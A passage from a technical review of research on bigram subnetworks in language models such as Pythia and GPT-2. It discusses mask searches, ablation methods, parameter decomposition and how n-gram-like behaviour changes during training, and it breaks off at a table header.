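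Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, interpret such differences more modestly. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a task in which the model had to copy a token that had followed the same short sequence earlier in the text. They drew the tokens at random from bands of similar frequency, so ordinary bigram statistics could not help.

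Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but edges that appeared in only one frequency band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from different bands were also interchangeable. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from many equally valid descriptions of a single mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests told the two apart.

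On this reading, a second bigram subnetwork with different weights would not necessarily mean that the model has a second bigram mechanism. Chang and Bergen want a simple base to which researchers can add other circuits, and one subnetwork is enough for that even if others exist.

Repeating the search with a penalty for reusing the first subnetwork's weights would show how much the choice of weights can vary. Two random subsets of 1.38 million weights in Pythia 1B would share only about 2,400. If the second search found a subnetwork that shared almost no weights with the first and still reached an *r* of 0.959, it would be hard to call either one *the* place where the model stores bigrams. If the correlation fell sharply, the first subnetwork would look much less arbitrary.

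### Removing parts in any combination

A stricter approach starts from what the complete model does and demands more of the parts one leaves out. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), half of them from the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

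$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input, through $V_c$, and writes one direction of output, through $U_c$. A separate small network estimates each subcomponent's importance, from 0 to 1, at each position in a text. The subcomponents that matter for "New" can therefore differ from those that matter for "weather", whereas a bigram subnetwork uses the same mask for every token.

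An unimportant subcomponent must be removable, fully or partly, together with any combination of the other unimportant ones. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one part adds 2 to the score of "ideas" after "New" and another subtracts 2. Both would seem unnecessary if everything were removed at once, because their effects cancel, but both count as important under the stricter test, because removing only one changes the prediction. Trying combinations also detects the opposite problem, shown by the three edges in GPT-2, where each can be removed alone but no two can be removed together.

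Trying every combination of removals is impossible, so the method samples them. It picks some at random and others adversarially, using an optimiser to search for the combination that changes the model's output most.

Chang and Bergen's search tests only one case, in which every weight outside the subnetwork is zero. One can't simply apply the Goodfire standard to the result, because restoring the other weights is supposed to improve on the bigram predictions. The search also tries to match a bigram table from outside the model, while the decomposition looks for the parts that produce the model's own output. The decomposition is therefore less likely to create a function that the model lacks, though it still could.

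So far the method only partly meets its own standard. The paper's web version (May 2026) reports results for a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. The divergence between the model's original output and its output after adversarial removals was 0.83 nats when the optimiser took 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. For comparison, a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary would diverge from the model by at most 10.8 nats. The decomposition therefore tolerates a weak adversary but fails completely against a stronger one. The developers say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, so how robust a good decomposition should be is still an open question.

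The table shows how many subcomponents each layer of this model uses.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Average number important per position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |

The first layer has the most subcomponents and uses the smallest share of them at any one position. We would expect this if many of them handled particular tokens or small groups of tokens, but other kinds of specialisation would give the same pattern. The layer's 3,709 subcomponents are far too few for each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary to have its own. The average subcomponent is also important at about one position in 80, which is much too often for a detector of an ordinary word like "weather". But a few subcomponents that are important almost everywhere could be raising that average,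 even if many others are rarely important. The totals also combine attention and MLP matrices, so they don't show whether the first MLP layer contains parts tied to single tokens.

In the second layer's attention, one subcomponent responds to "it", including versions with a capital letter or a leading space, and another responds to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". Both affect how attention handles those words, but neither by itself predicts what comes next.

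The decomposition also leaves out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which hold much of the bigram information in Chang and Bergen's controls. A useful next step would be to compare the first-layer subcomponents that matter at "New" across many texts. If the same ones mattered in every text and raised the scores of "York" and "Zealand", they would be much better candidates for bigram computation in the working model than a mask that was only required to work with everything else switched off.

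## Removing the bigram subnetwork and reading the damage

Ablating a bigram subnetwork means reversing its mask, which sets the subnetwork's weights to zero and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the intact model relies on the subnetwork, ablation should make the model's predictions worse. Chang and Bergen found that they get drastically worse, even in a billion-parameter model that loses fewer than one in 500 of its masked weights. They conclude that bigram subnetworks are necessary as well as sufficient, but the damage may have little to do with bigrams.

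### Three ablations

Chang and Bergen removed one of three subnetworks and measured the loss (average surprisal per token) on 1.2 million held-out tokens of web text. The three were the bigram subnetwork, a random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each weight block, and an optimal subnetwork. They found the optimal subnetwork with the same kind of mask search, but the target was the full model's output instead of a bigram table.

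Removing the bigram subnetwork raised the loss about as much as removing the optimal subnetwork did, and sometimes more, while removing random weights left it almost unchanged. Chang and Bergen plot these losses but don't give the numerical values.

The paper describes the optimal subnetworks in this comparison as slightly larger than the bigram ones. That is fair for GPT-2 small, where the optimal subnetwork has 1.3 times as many weights, but the ratio is 5.4 in Pythia 1B and 6.9 in GPT-2 large. These larger ratios make the result more striking, since removing far fewer weights did similar damage. The similar damage may also mean that both ablations broke the larger models so badly that the difference between them no longer showed up in the loss.

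Random removal is a weak baseline because losing a random 0.17% of Pythia 1B should do little damage. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites work in which Jaiswal and co-authors deleted the smallest 30% to 50% of the weights in pretrained transformers, without retraining, and performance did not collapse.

The sample texts show the same contrast. Given the opening "This is a sentence that", GPT-2 large wrote a fluent passage about the "right to be forgotten" in European law after losing the random weights. Without the bigram subnetwork, it produced only line breaks, and Pythia 1B produced no visible words. Chang and Bergen describe such output as repetition of a single frequent token.

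They sampled these texts at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates the differences between token probabilities. If a line break has a probability of 0.5 and the next most likely token 0.1, this temperature raises the odds between them from 5 to 1 to more than 200 to 1. A page of line breaks therefore shows that the line break was clearly the most likely token, but not that its probability was close to 1. The loss is a better guide to the damage because it doesn't depend on the sampling temperature.

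### Weights in common with the optimal subnetwork

In Pythia 1B, 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork's weights also belong to the optimal subnetwork. The bigram mask keeps 0.171% of the masked weights and the optimal mask 0.930%. If the two masks were independent, their expected overlap would be the product of these densities, 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the masked weights, or about 12,800 weights.

But both masks may favour the same parts of the model, which raises the overlap one should expect by chance. Suppose a model has two blocks of 1,000 weights, and two masks each keep 100 random weights from the first block and none from the second. Each mask keeps 5% of the model, so the simple product predicts 5 shared weights. Within the first block each keeps 10%, so the right expectation is 10. In general,

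$$\text{expected overlap} = \sum_k s_k\, p_k\, q_k$$

where $s_k$ is block $k$'s share of all masked weights, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the fractions of that block that the two masks keep. For Pythia 1B this comes to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about 34,300 weights. The two subnetworks actually share about 524,000, which is 15.3 times as many.

| Model | Optimal size ÷ bigram size | Bigram weights inside optimal | Expected by chance | Times chance |
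|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.6 | 61.4% | 16.1% | 3.8 |
| Pythia 1B | 5.4 | 38.0% | 2.5% | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 1.6 | 22.1% | 3.1% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 1.3 | 14.3% | 2.0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 6.9 | 32.5% | 2.6% | 12.7 |

The last column is hard to compare across models because its maximum varies. In Pythia 160M, a bigram subnetwork wholly inside the optimal one would overlap with it at only 6.2 times chance, so 3.8 is a large overlap. In GPT-2 small, the maximum is about 51, and six out of every seven weights in the bigram subnetwork lie outside the optimal one.

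The overlaps are clearly too large to be due to chance, but there are more mundane possible explanations than a shared bigram mechanism. Matching by block controls for a shared preference for certain layers, but not one for large weights. A large weight usually affects the output more than a small one and counts the same toward sparsity, so any two sparse masks over one model might agree on many of the large weights. A random baseline with the same distribution of weight sizes would measure this effect. The two searches also had similar targets in practice, because optimal subnetworks this sparse behave much like bigram predictors.

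### Necessary for what?

Under Chang and Bergen's ideal of necessity, removing part of a model should subtract only that part's behaviour, where subtraction has a clear meaning. If the full model computes $f_0$ and the part computes $f_1$, the rest of the model should compute $f_0 - f_1$.

A model that had lost only its bigram computation could still favour "Zealand" after "New" in an article that had already mentioned New Zealand five times, because attention heads can copy a continuation from earlier in the text. In an article with no such clues, the model would lose its preference for "York" over "ideas" after "New". It would keep much of its skill and would be unlikely to produce endless line breaks.

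By this standard the ablation removes far too much. It shows that the weights are vital to the model, but not that their role in the model is bigram prediction. Chang and Bergen's wording reflects this difference, since they call the subnetworks sufficient for *bigram* predictions but necessary for *reasonable next-token* predictions, which are a different behaviour. The intact model's output isn't a bigram prediction, so the ablation can't take one away.

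The weights in the bigram subnetwork are probably not the only ones that could produce bigram predictions. A mask search succeeds even when the layers are random and only the embeddings are trained, so the weights left after the ablation almost certainly contain another bigram subnetwork, though perhaps a much denser one. Chang and Bergen say that their subnetworks need not include every weight that could affect the behaviour.

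### Zero is an arbitrary replacement

Part of the collapse may come from setting the removed weights to zero. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose one input averages 10 and varies by about 1 from token to token, and its weight is 0.8. Setting the weight to zero removes a variation of about 0.8, which may carry information about the tokens. It also lowers the neuron's total by an average of 8. The neuron may then no longer activate on words that used to activate it, and later layers receive vectors unlike any in training.

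Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral state for a component. Other researchers substitute the component's average output or add random noise. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss, so that the substitute itself causes as little of the damage as possible.

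These methods replace the outputs of whole components, but mean replacement is easy to adapt to scattered weights. For neuron $i$ with bias $c_i$, inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{ij}$, the total input would become

$$z_i = c_i + \sum_{j\ \text{kept}} w_{ij}\, x_j + \sum_{j\ \text{removed}} w_{ij}\, \mu_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of $x_j$ in the intact model. In the example, the neuron would keep its 8 and lose only the variation. The last sum is a constant, so one can simply add it to the bias. The correction is inexact in later layers, where earlier removals have already changed the inputs, but it is much gentler than zero. If most of the loss came back, the original damage was mainly a shift in averages. If the model still collapsed, the removed weights must carry information that differs from token to token.

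Chang and Bergen report only zero ablation. Li and Subramani found that the choice between zero and mean ablation mattered little. They tested six tasks, including two-digit addition and the Mary-and-John task, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. When they ablated circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they had chosen the circuit. These results make it less likely that the use of zero ablation alone explains Chang and Bergen's result. However, the correlation was lower for single neurons than for the larger components, and Chang and Bergen removed individual weights, which are smaller still.

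### Single weights that break a model

Yu and co-authors reported in 2024 that some language models depend on a few individual weights, which they called Super Weights. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the weights Yu's team had listed in five models and confirmed the effect in all of them. In OLMo-7B, perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal) rose from 9.59 to 42,024. The loss rose from 2.3 to 10.6 nats, close to that of a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold.

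These weights sit in the matrices that write MLP outputs to the residual stream, where they produce extreme activations. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tested. Earlier work found that such extreme values stay the same whatever the input. They therefore can't carry information about whether "York" or "Zealand" comes next, yet the model fails without them.

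If a bigram subnetwork contained a few Super Weights, removing it would wreck the model regardless of what the other million weights did. The search might well keep them, since the subnetwork also needs activations in a usable range. But not all models have Super Weights. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. They did not test Pythia or GPT-2, and Chang and Bergen do not report looking for Super Weights in their subnetworks.

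A quick test could show whether a handful of weights accounts for the collapse. Swapping the ones and zeros in the mask that Chang and Bergen released for Pythia 160M gives the ablated model, and one could then restore the ten or twenty weights behind the largest activation spikes. Mean replacement would also help if it used a separate average for each token position, because these spikes tend to occur at fixed positions.

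OLMo-7B also shows that a model can keep some abilities even when its loss is very high. After the ablation, it still answered 60.5% of four-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%, while guessing would give about 25%. The test only requires the model to assign the correct answer a higher probability than the other three. A model without its bigram subnetwork might likewise generate only line breaks but still rank "Mary" above "John" where "Mary" is correct, and neither its loss nor its sample texts would show this.

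### General machinery and specific damage

The largest share of the bigram subnetwork lies in the first MLP layer, and later layers of GPT-2 seem to depend on that layer's output to identify the current token. If the ablation corrupts this output, the later layers lose that information, and the model can base its predictions on little more than word frequency. That would be consistent with the endless line breaks, even if the removed weights never raised the score of any likely next token.

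Removing the matched random subnetwork, which has just as many weights in the first MLP layer, does almost no harm, so the layer's fragility doesn't explain the damage by itself. But a random choice probably leaves most of the important weights in place, whether or not they matter for bigram prediction.

Li and Subramani's results show how little a random control says about specificity. For each task they found the circuit that mattered to it, then compared the damage from ablating that circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. With $\Delta_A^B$ for the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after the removal of task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

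$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task no more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Yet for most tasks, removing these circuits did more damage than removing random sets of the same size and composition. The circuits therefore passed the kind of control that Chang and Bergen used, even though they were hardly specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani attribute this low specificity to components that the circuits share. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP layers.

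Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. I would not infer that a bigram subnetwork is specific too, even though it consists of individual weights. The six tasks need different knowledge on different inputs, while every prediction in every text depends on reading the current token.

In reply, Chang and Bergen can point to the overlap with optimal subnetworks and to the first layer's turn towards the prediction. The overlap would be expected if both searches kept the bigram computation, but also if both kept general machinery that any working subnetwork needs. The turn is better evidence because it ties the subnetwork to something the full model does between tokens and predictions. But Chang and Bergen measured it in the subnetwork on its own, and a part that can produce the turn may not be the part that produces it in the full model. Running the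 rotation test on the *ablated* model would be more direct. Their case would be considerably stronger if the turn disappeared without the bigram subnetwork but survived the removal of other weights that damaged the model equally.

### Splitting the damage by token

To test whether the ablation specifically impairs bigram prediction, one could sort the held-out tokens by their surprisal under the bigram model and see where the ablation raises the full model's surprisal most. If surprisal rises only on tokens that the bigram model predicts well, that would suggest that the removed weights compute bigram predictions.

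Comparing how much each token's surprisal rises after ablation would be misleading. Suppose the ablated model is so broken that every actual next token has a surprisal of 10 nats. Surprisal then rises by 9.5 nats for a token that the intact model predicted at 0.5, but by only 4 for one that it predicted at 6. Because tokens that are easy for the bigram model tend to be easy for the full model as well, a complete collapse would look like specific damage to bigram predictions.

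The test should therefore compare tokens that the intact model predicts equally well. "York" after "New" might have a surprisal of 0.5 nats because the pair is common. A rare surname might have the same surprisal because the article has already used it six times, although its surprisal under the bigram model is 9 nats. If the ablation hurts the prediction of "York" much more than that of the surname, the removed weights are at least partly specific to bigrams. If it hurts both equally, the damage is general. Some harm to the surname would be understandable either way, because copying it also requires the model to recognise the current token.

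Multiplying the subnetwork's weights by 0.9 instead of zero would also help, because it would keep the activations closer to their usual range and show which predictions weaken first. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey did something similar with a method that splits a network into directions in the space of its weights. They examined the extent to which a change along one direction affects only the inputs for which that part of the network is relevant.

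The test also needs a comparison subnetwork whose removal does a similar amount of damage. A mask search could look for weights that predict the next token using only the token before the current one. Such a subnetwork would need much of the same general computation but different information. If removing it hurt predictions of the same tokens as removing the bigram subnetwork, we could learn little about bigrams from the damage.

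### Building up from the bigram subnetwork

Chang and Bergen are more interested in the reverse of ablation. They propose starting from the bigram subnetwork, adding a circuit whose function researchers think they understand, and checking whether the predictions change as expected. If the subnetwork computes $f_0$ and the circuit computes $f_1$, the two together should compute $f_0 + f_1$. Ablating a circuit from a full model can't show this, because the circuit may rely on features that other parts of the model compute.

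In the Mary-and-John task, the bigram subnetwork alone bases its prediction only on the final "to", so the rest of the sentence should not favor either name. Researchers could then restore the attention heads in the published circuit and check whether "Mary" becomes more likely than "John". Repeating the test with the same number of unrelated heads would show whether any extra weights have that effect. As researchers restored more circuits, the gap in loss between the partial model and the full one would measure how much of the model they could explain.

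Success would be informative, but failure would not necessarily mean that the circuit is wrong. The heads in the published circuit learned to read a residual stream to which the whole first MLP layer contributes. The bigram subnetwork keeps few of that layer's weights, chosen for next-token scores, and they may not supply the features that later heads use to recognise a name, so a correct circuit could fail because its inputs are missing. Wang and colleagues also replaced the parts outside their circuit with average outputs, whereas the bigram subnetwork sets them to zero.

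The base is also smaller than what one would add to it. The bigram subnetwork has 904,866 weights, fewer than five whole attention heads in GPT-2 small, which have about 197,000 each. Chang and Bergen argue that such a sparse and simple base contains little that an added circuit could use. That is true of the base, but several whole heads together could still contain computations that nobody has identified. Masking individual weights within the heads would make the additions smaller and the test cleaner.

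Nobody appears to have published this experiment as of October 2026, although Chang and Bergen have released bigram subnetworks for GPT-2 and Pythia. The closest result that Li and Subramani mention is from Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), who combined circuits for simple string edits into circuits for more complex ones. Their result shows that circuits can sometimes be combined, at least for closely related operations. Nobody appears to have tested whether circuits can be combined with a bigram predictor in the same way.

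## Following bigram computation through training

Chang and Bergen repeated their mask search on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They wanted to find out whether the model's bigram computation is a leftover from early training or something that training kept improving, which can't be determined from the finished model. Their results need to be compared with the behavior of the complete models over the same period, because a complete model resembles a bigram model only for a short time.

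### From word frequencies to longer contexts

Early in training, a language model predicts much like a table of word frequencies, then a bigram table, then tables based on longer sequences. An n-gram model predicts each token from the *n*−1 tokens before it, so word frequencies are the case *n* = 1 and bigrams the case *n* = 2. Chang and Bergen described these stages in 2022, and Choshen and co-authors reported an early resemblance to bigrams the same year. In 2024, Chang, Tu and Bergen followed five copies of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and found that the stages continue at least to *n* = 5. Researchers describe this as "overfitting" to n-grams, meaning that the model's predictions are closer to the n-gram table's than they will be later.

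Suppose a text begins "The sheep farm in New" and the next word is "Zealand". With made-up but realistic figures, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Probability of "Zealand" | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 50,257 | 10.8 |
| Word frequencies | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 |
| Bigrams | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Longer context | 0.90 | 0.11 |

In the last step, the model's predictions move away from the bigram table and become more accurate. But the model can still keep its bigram computation. Another part of the network could add 3.3 to the score of "Zealand" because sheep appear earlier in the text, raising its probability from 0.25 to 0.90 without changing the bigram contribution. We can't determine from the output alone whether this happened.

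### The same stages in other architectures

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested how general the pattern is with 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each model separately. The Pythia models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each of the five smallest sizes had ten copies trained with different random seeds. Another group had trained the eight GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The researchers trained the other 18 models themselves, six each of the Pythia transformer, the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV. These had 130 to 169 million parameters and trained for only 4,000 steps, but all three architectures saw the same text in the same order.

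For each instance, the researchers computed the log-probability of 77,999 words in natural sentences that did not occur in the training data. They correlated these values with n-gram log-probabilities, for *n* from 1 to 5, calculated from the model's training corpus. They used whole-word n-grams because the models' tokenizers differ.

In every family of models, the correlation with word frequencies peaked first, followed by the correlations with progressively longer n-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, so the models moved away from the simpler tables. Larger models moved further away, which fits the final bigram correlations of the complete Pythia models, which are lower at larger sizes. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to rely on anything much better than short n-grams.

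The log-probabilities of the 18 models trained on identical text also agreed closely, with an overall correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 on, even across architectures. Bigram-like behaviour early in training therefore can't depend on attention or anything else specific to transformers. The timing varies, however, so a step number from one model is a poor guide to the timing in another. Larger Pythia models generally go through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but larger GPT-2 models go through them later. The models trained on OpenWebText also tend to need fewer steps than Pythia, even though each of their steps covers about half a million tokens rather than Pythia's two million.

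In the study, three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The regression has no bigram term, so this figure is only limited evidence about bigrams. The fit is best very early in training, when the influence of word frequency peaks. The explained variance then declines, but it stays above 50% even in the largest models. Word frequency keeps some influence throughout training, and the models continue to give common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities would justify.

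### Measuring the distance to an n-gram table

Correlation ignores scale, so these stages could in principle be partly an artefact of the measure. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used a stricter one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $q_n(b)$ is the n-gram probability of a next token $b$ and $p(b)$ is the model's, the divergence at one position is

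$$D(q_n \,\|\, p) = \sum_b q_n(b) \log \frac{q_n(b)}{p(b)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For *n* = 2, it differs from the cross-entropy that Chang and Bergen's mask search minimises only by the entropy of the bigram table, which doesn't depend on the model.

The researchers averaged the divergence over about 125,000 positions in Wikipedia text at 19 checkpoints of Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, and found that it fell and then rose. The output was closest to word frequencies at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger, so the first stage ends well before 1% of training is complete. These steps are neighbouring checkpoints, so the difference between the models is uncertain, but its direction agrees with Michaelov and colleagues' finding that the stages come earlier in larger Pythia models. The n-gram tables came from Wikipedia rather than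 Pythia's training data, so the exact minima might shift with tables that match the training data better.

The paper's main subject is a quantity called Concept Energy, which is easy to mistake for evidence about bigram prediction. The researchers train a linear probe to read some property from the residual stream, and take the directions that the probe uses. They then compute what share of the squared length of the loss gradients lies along those directions. With $\pi$ for that share, $k$ for the number of directions and $d$ for the width of the stream,

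$$\text{Concept Energy} = \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k/d} - \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k/d}$$

where the control probe learns randomly assigned labels. A high value means that the next-token loss is unusually sensitive to the directions that encode the property.

One of the twelve properties is a bigram log-probability, and its Concept Energy tends to rise late in training. The probe's target is $\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the current token and $x_{t-1}$ the one before it, so the probe measures how predictable the current token was. At "York" in "New York", the target is the logarithm of 0.60, whatever comes after "York". Because a bigram prediction concerns the next token, the late rise does not by itself show that training is still working on bigram predictions long after the model's output has moved away from them.

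The probe's accuracy supports this reading. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, the probe explains 82% of the variance for pairs it wasn't trained on. It could hardly do so from the stream at "New", which cannot contain the information that "York" came next. The late rise in Concept Energy is therefore not evidence that the model kept learning bigram predictions. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also caution that Concept Energy describes the geometry of the gradients and doesn't show that a model uses the property.

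### Comparing checkpoints at a fixed size

To track the subnetworks through training, Chang and Bergen ran the mask search on 16 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B, and on 21 checkpoints of the retrained GPT-2 small. They used five values of λ (0, 1, 10, 100 and 500) at each checkpoint. The 265 searches would take roughly 1,100 to 3,200 hours on one GPU.

The same λ keeps different numbers of weights at different checkpoints, so a subnetwork might have a higher bigram surprisal correlation either because the model holds bigram information more compactly or because the search kept more weights. To separate these effects, Chang and Bergen fitted a power law at each checkpoint that predicts the correlation from the number of active parameters. They then used each curve to estimate *r* at 500,000, 1 million and 10 million active parameters.

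One power law that levels off, as these correlations do, is

$$r(N) = c - a N^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $c$ is the ceiling. Take the fully trained Pythia 1B and set the ceiling at 0.987, the best *r* for any of its subnetworks. The selected subnetwork reached 0.959 with 1.38 million weights, and Chang and Bergen's own curve gives 0.919 for 500,000. A curve through these two points has $b \approx 0.88$ and predicts an *r* of about 0.950 for 1 million weights and 0.982 for 10 million. No such curve can hold for every size, because a mask that keeps all the weights gives back the complete model, whose *r* is much lower.

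Each curve is based on at most five searches, so the estimates are rough, particularly for small subnetworks. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, the search with λ = 100 keeps well over 500,000 weights, so the estimate at 500,000 weights must depend heavily on the single search with λ = 500.

### The subnetwork peaks after the model does

In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks' estimated bigram correlation peaks at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the complete model is most like a bigram model. The delay is over 1,000 steps in the other two models. Chang and Bergen conclude that models continue to learn bigram distributions after this learning has become harder to see in their output. On this view, a model that has started to use longer contexts is still improving its estimate of how often "Zealand" follows "New". The tables that Chen and colleagues read from OLMo's weights also assigned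 more probability to common pairs as training progressed.

Step 4,000 is less than 3% of the way through training. Between then and the final step, 143,000, the estimated *r* for a subnetwork with 500,000 active parameters falls from 0.949 to 0.919, so the share of variation in bigram surprisals that it leaves unexplained rises from 9.9% to 15.5%. Over the same period, the subnetworks spread from the first MLP layer to later layers and increasingly to attention.

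Chang and Bergen call this change decompression. The example curve reaches 0.949 at almost exactly 1 million weights, so the finished model needs about twice as many weights as the model at step 4,000 for an equally good bigram predictor. Lepori and colleagues sometimes saw sizes vary by at least that much when they repeated a search on the same model, so I would not trust a comparison of only two checkpoints. But the decline appears across a series of checkpoints and in all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

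The finished model still retains its bigrams, since a search without a sparsity penalty reaches 0.987. The cautious interpretation of the peak is that a small mask can extract bigrams most efficiently at that point in training. Chang and Bergen go further and suggest that it might mark the time when a model has fully "learned" bigrams.

### Are the weights reused?

Chang and Bergen suggest that the decline may occur because later training partly "exapts" the weights for more nuanced predictions. In evolutionary biology, a trait is exapted when it evolved for one function and came to serve another, as feathers may have kept animals warm before they helped them fly. Suppose that at step 4,000 a neuron responds to "New" and raises the probabilities of "York" and "Zealand" in roughly the right proportions. Later, the model might use the same neuron to promote place names in general, while attention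 heads use earlier words in the sentence to choose between them. On its own, the neuron would then get the proportions wrong, and a bigram subnetwork would need extra weights to correct it.

The spread to later layers fits this explanation, but it fits others equally well. Training could have moved the bigram computation to different weights, or divided it among more of them, without repurposing the old ones. The change may also have happened outside the layers. The embedding and unembedding matrices, which the mask leaves intact, change during training too, and without a sparsity penalty they let even random layers do almost as well as trained ones. If the embeddings at step 4,000 suit bigram prediction better than the final ones, a smaller mask would be enough at that step regardless of what the layers were doing.

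Swapping the embedding and unembedding matrices between checkpoints would show whether the decline comes from them or from the layers. One search would use the final layers with the matrices from step 4,000, and another would use the layers from step 4,000 with the final matrices. Both combinations would be at a disadvantage because their layers and matrices weren't trained together, but the search worked despite a worse mismatch when the layers were random.

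Distinguishing reuse from relocation requires tracking individual weights across checkpoints. Chang and Bergen report which layers the subnetworks lie in at each checkpoint, but not how many weights the subnetworks from two checkpoints share. High overlap between the masks from step 4,000 and step 143,000 would be evidence for reuse, but low overlap would be hard to interpret without repeated searches on a single checkpoint. Two equally good masks for the same model may also differ in most of their weights.

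A better test would apply the mask from step 4,000 to the final model in two ways. Keeping only those weights would show how well they still predict bigrams, and removing them from the complete model would show whether it still depends on them. If training reused these weights, they should be worse at predicting bigrams but still important, especially for words that the model can predict only from context. If the computation moved elsewhere and the old weights were no longer used, removing them should do little harm. A shift in the damage towards context-dependent words between step 4,000 and the end of training would be more informative than the size of the damage alone, since losing general machinery also hurts predictions from context.

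### A circuit that became sparser

Decompression is not the general rule for computations in Pythia. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed a circuit for number agreement in Pythia 1B and ten differently seeded copies of Pythia 410M. The circuit makes a model continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A bigram model can't tell these apart, because both end in "cabinet". At step 512, all the models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject, and each got less than 2% of the sentence pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia 1B got 99.0% right and the median copy of Pythia 410M got 96.9%. Accuracy was slightly lower at the end of training.

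To measure the circuit, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons at the subject ("key" or "keys") by an estimate of their effect on the choice of verb. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half the model's preference for the right verb. Swapping in the activations from the other sentence of the pair had to shift the preference at least halfway to the other verb.

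This group generally shrank after the models had learned the task and levelled off about halfway through training. In two copies of Pythia 410M it later grew sharply, at the same time as jumps in their training loss. In Pythia 1B it fell from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. The counts are interpolated between powers of two, so small differences mean little.

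This contrasts with bigram subnetworks, but the two studies measured different things. Yao and colleagues counted whole neurons that control a choice between two verbs while the rest of the model keeps running. A bigram subnetwork consists of individual weights that must reproduce an entire distribution with everything else switched off. The two computations could also plausibly develop differently. A finished model still has to make verbs agree with their subjects, so training can keep refining that circuit. But the model no longer outputs bigram predictions, and the loss doesn't reward keeping them in a form that a small mask can extract. Running the same mask search for number agreement at each checkpoint would show how much of the contrast comes from the methods.

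In the agreement study, all 21 neurons in the group at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the group at the end of training. But the way they affected the verb had changed. Early on, two attention heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important.

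The researchers traced the change by altering a neuron's activation twice, once normally and once while holding a head's input from that neuron's position fixed. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through that head. Over training, most of the neurons switched from the old route to the new one. This is a limited form of reuse, since the neurons kept the same task and changed only their route. The same method could show whether the neurons that respond to "New" still raise the score of "York" directly at the end of training or have come to work mainly through attention heads that read the context.

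## Measuring how much of the output bigram computation explains

Three quantities are easy to confuse because each can be expressed as a percentage: how closely a language model's output resembles a bigram table, how much of that output is caused by bigram computation inside the model, and how much of the model's accuracy a bigram table could achieve by itself. The first is poor evidence of the second, because a model can produce output that resembles a bigram table without containing anything like one, or can compute the table and then add so much from context that the output looks quite different. Neither of these two quantities shows how accurate a bigram table would be by itself.

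### Shared variance in surprisals

The squared bigram surprisal correlation is the share of variance in a model's surprisals that a linear fit to the bigram surprisals explains. The table shows this share for the eight complete models Chang and Bergen tested.

| Complete model | *r* | Shared variance |
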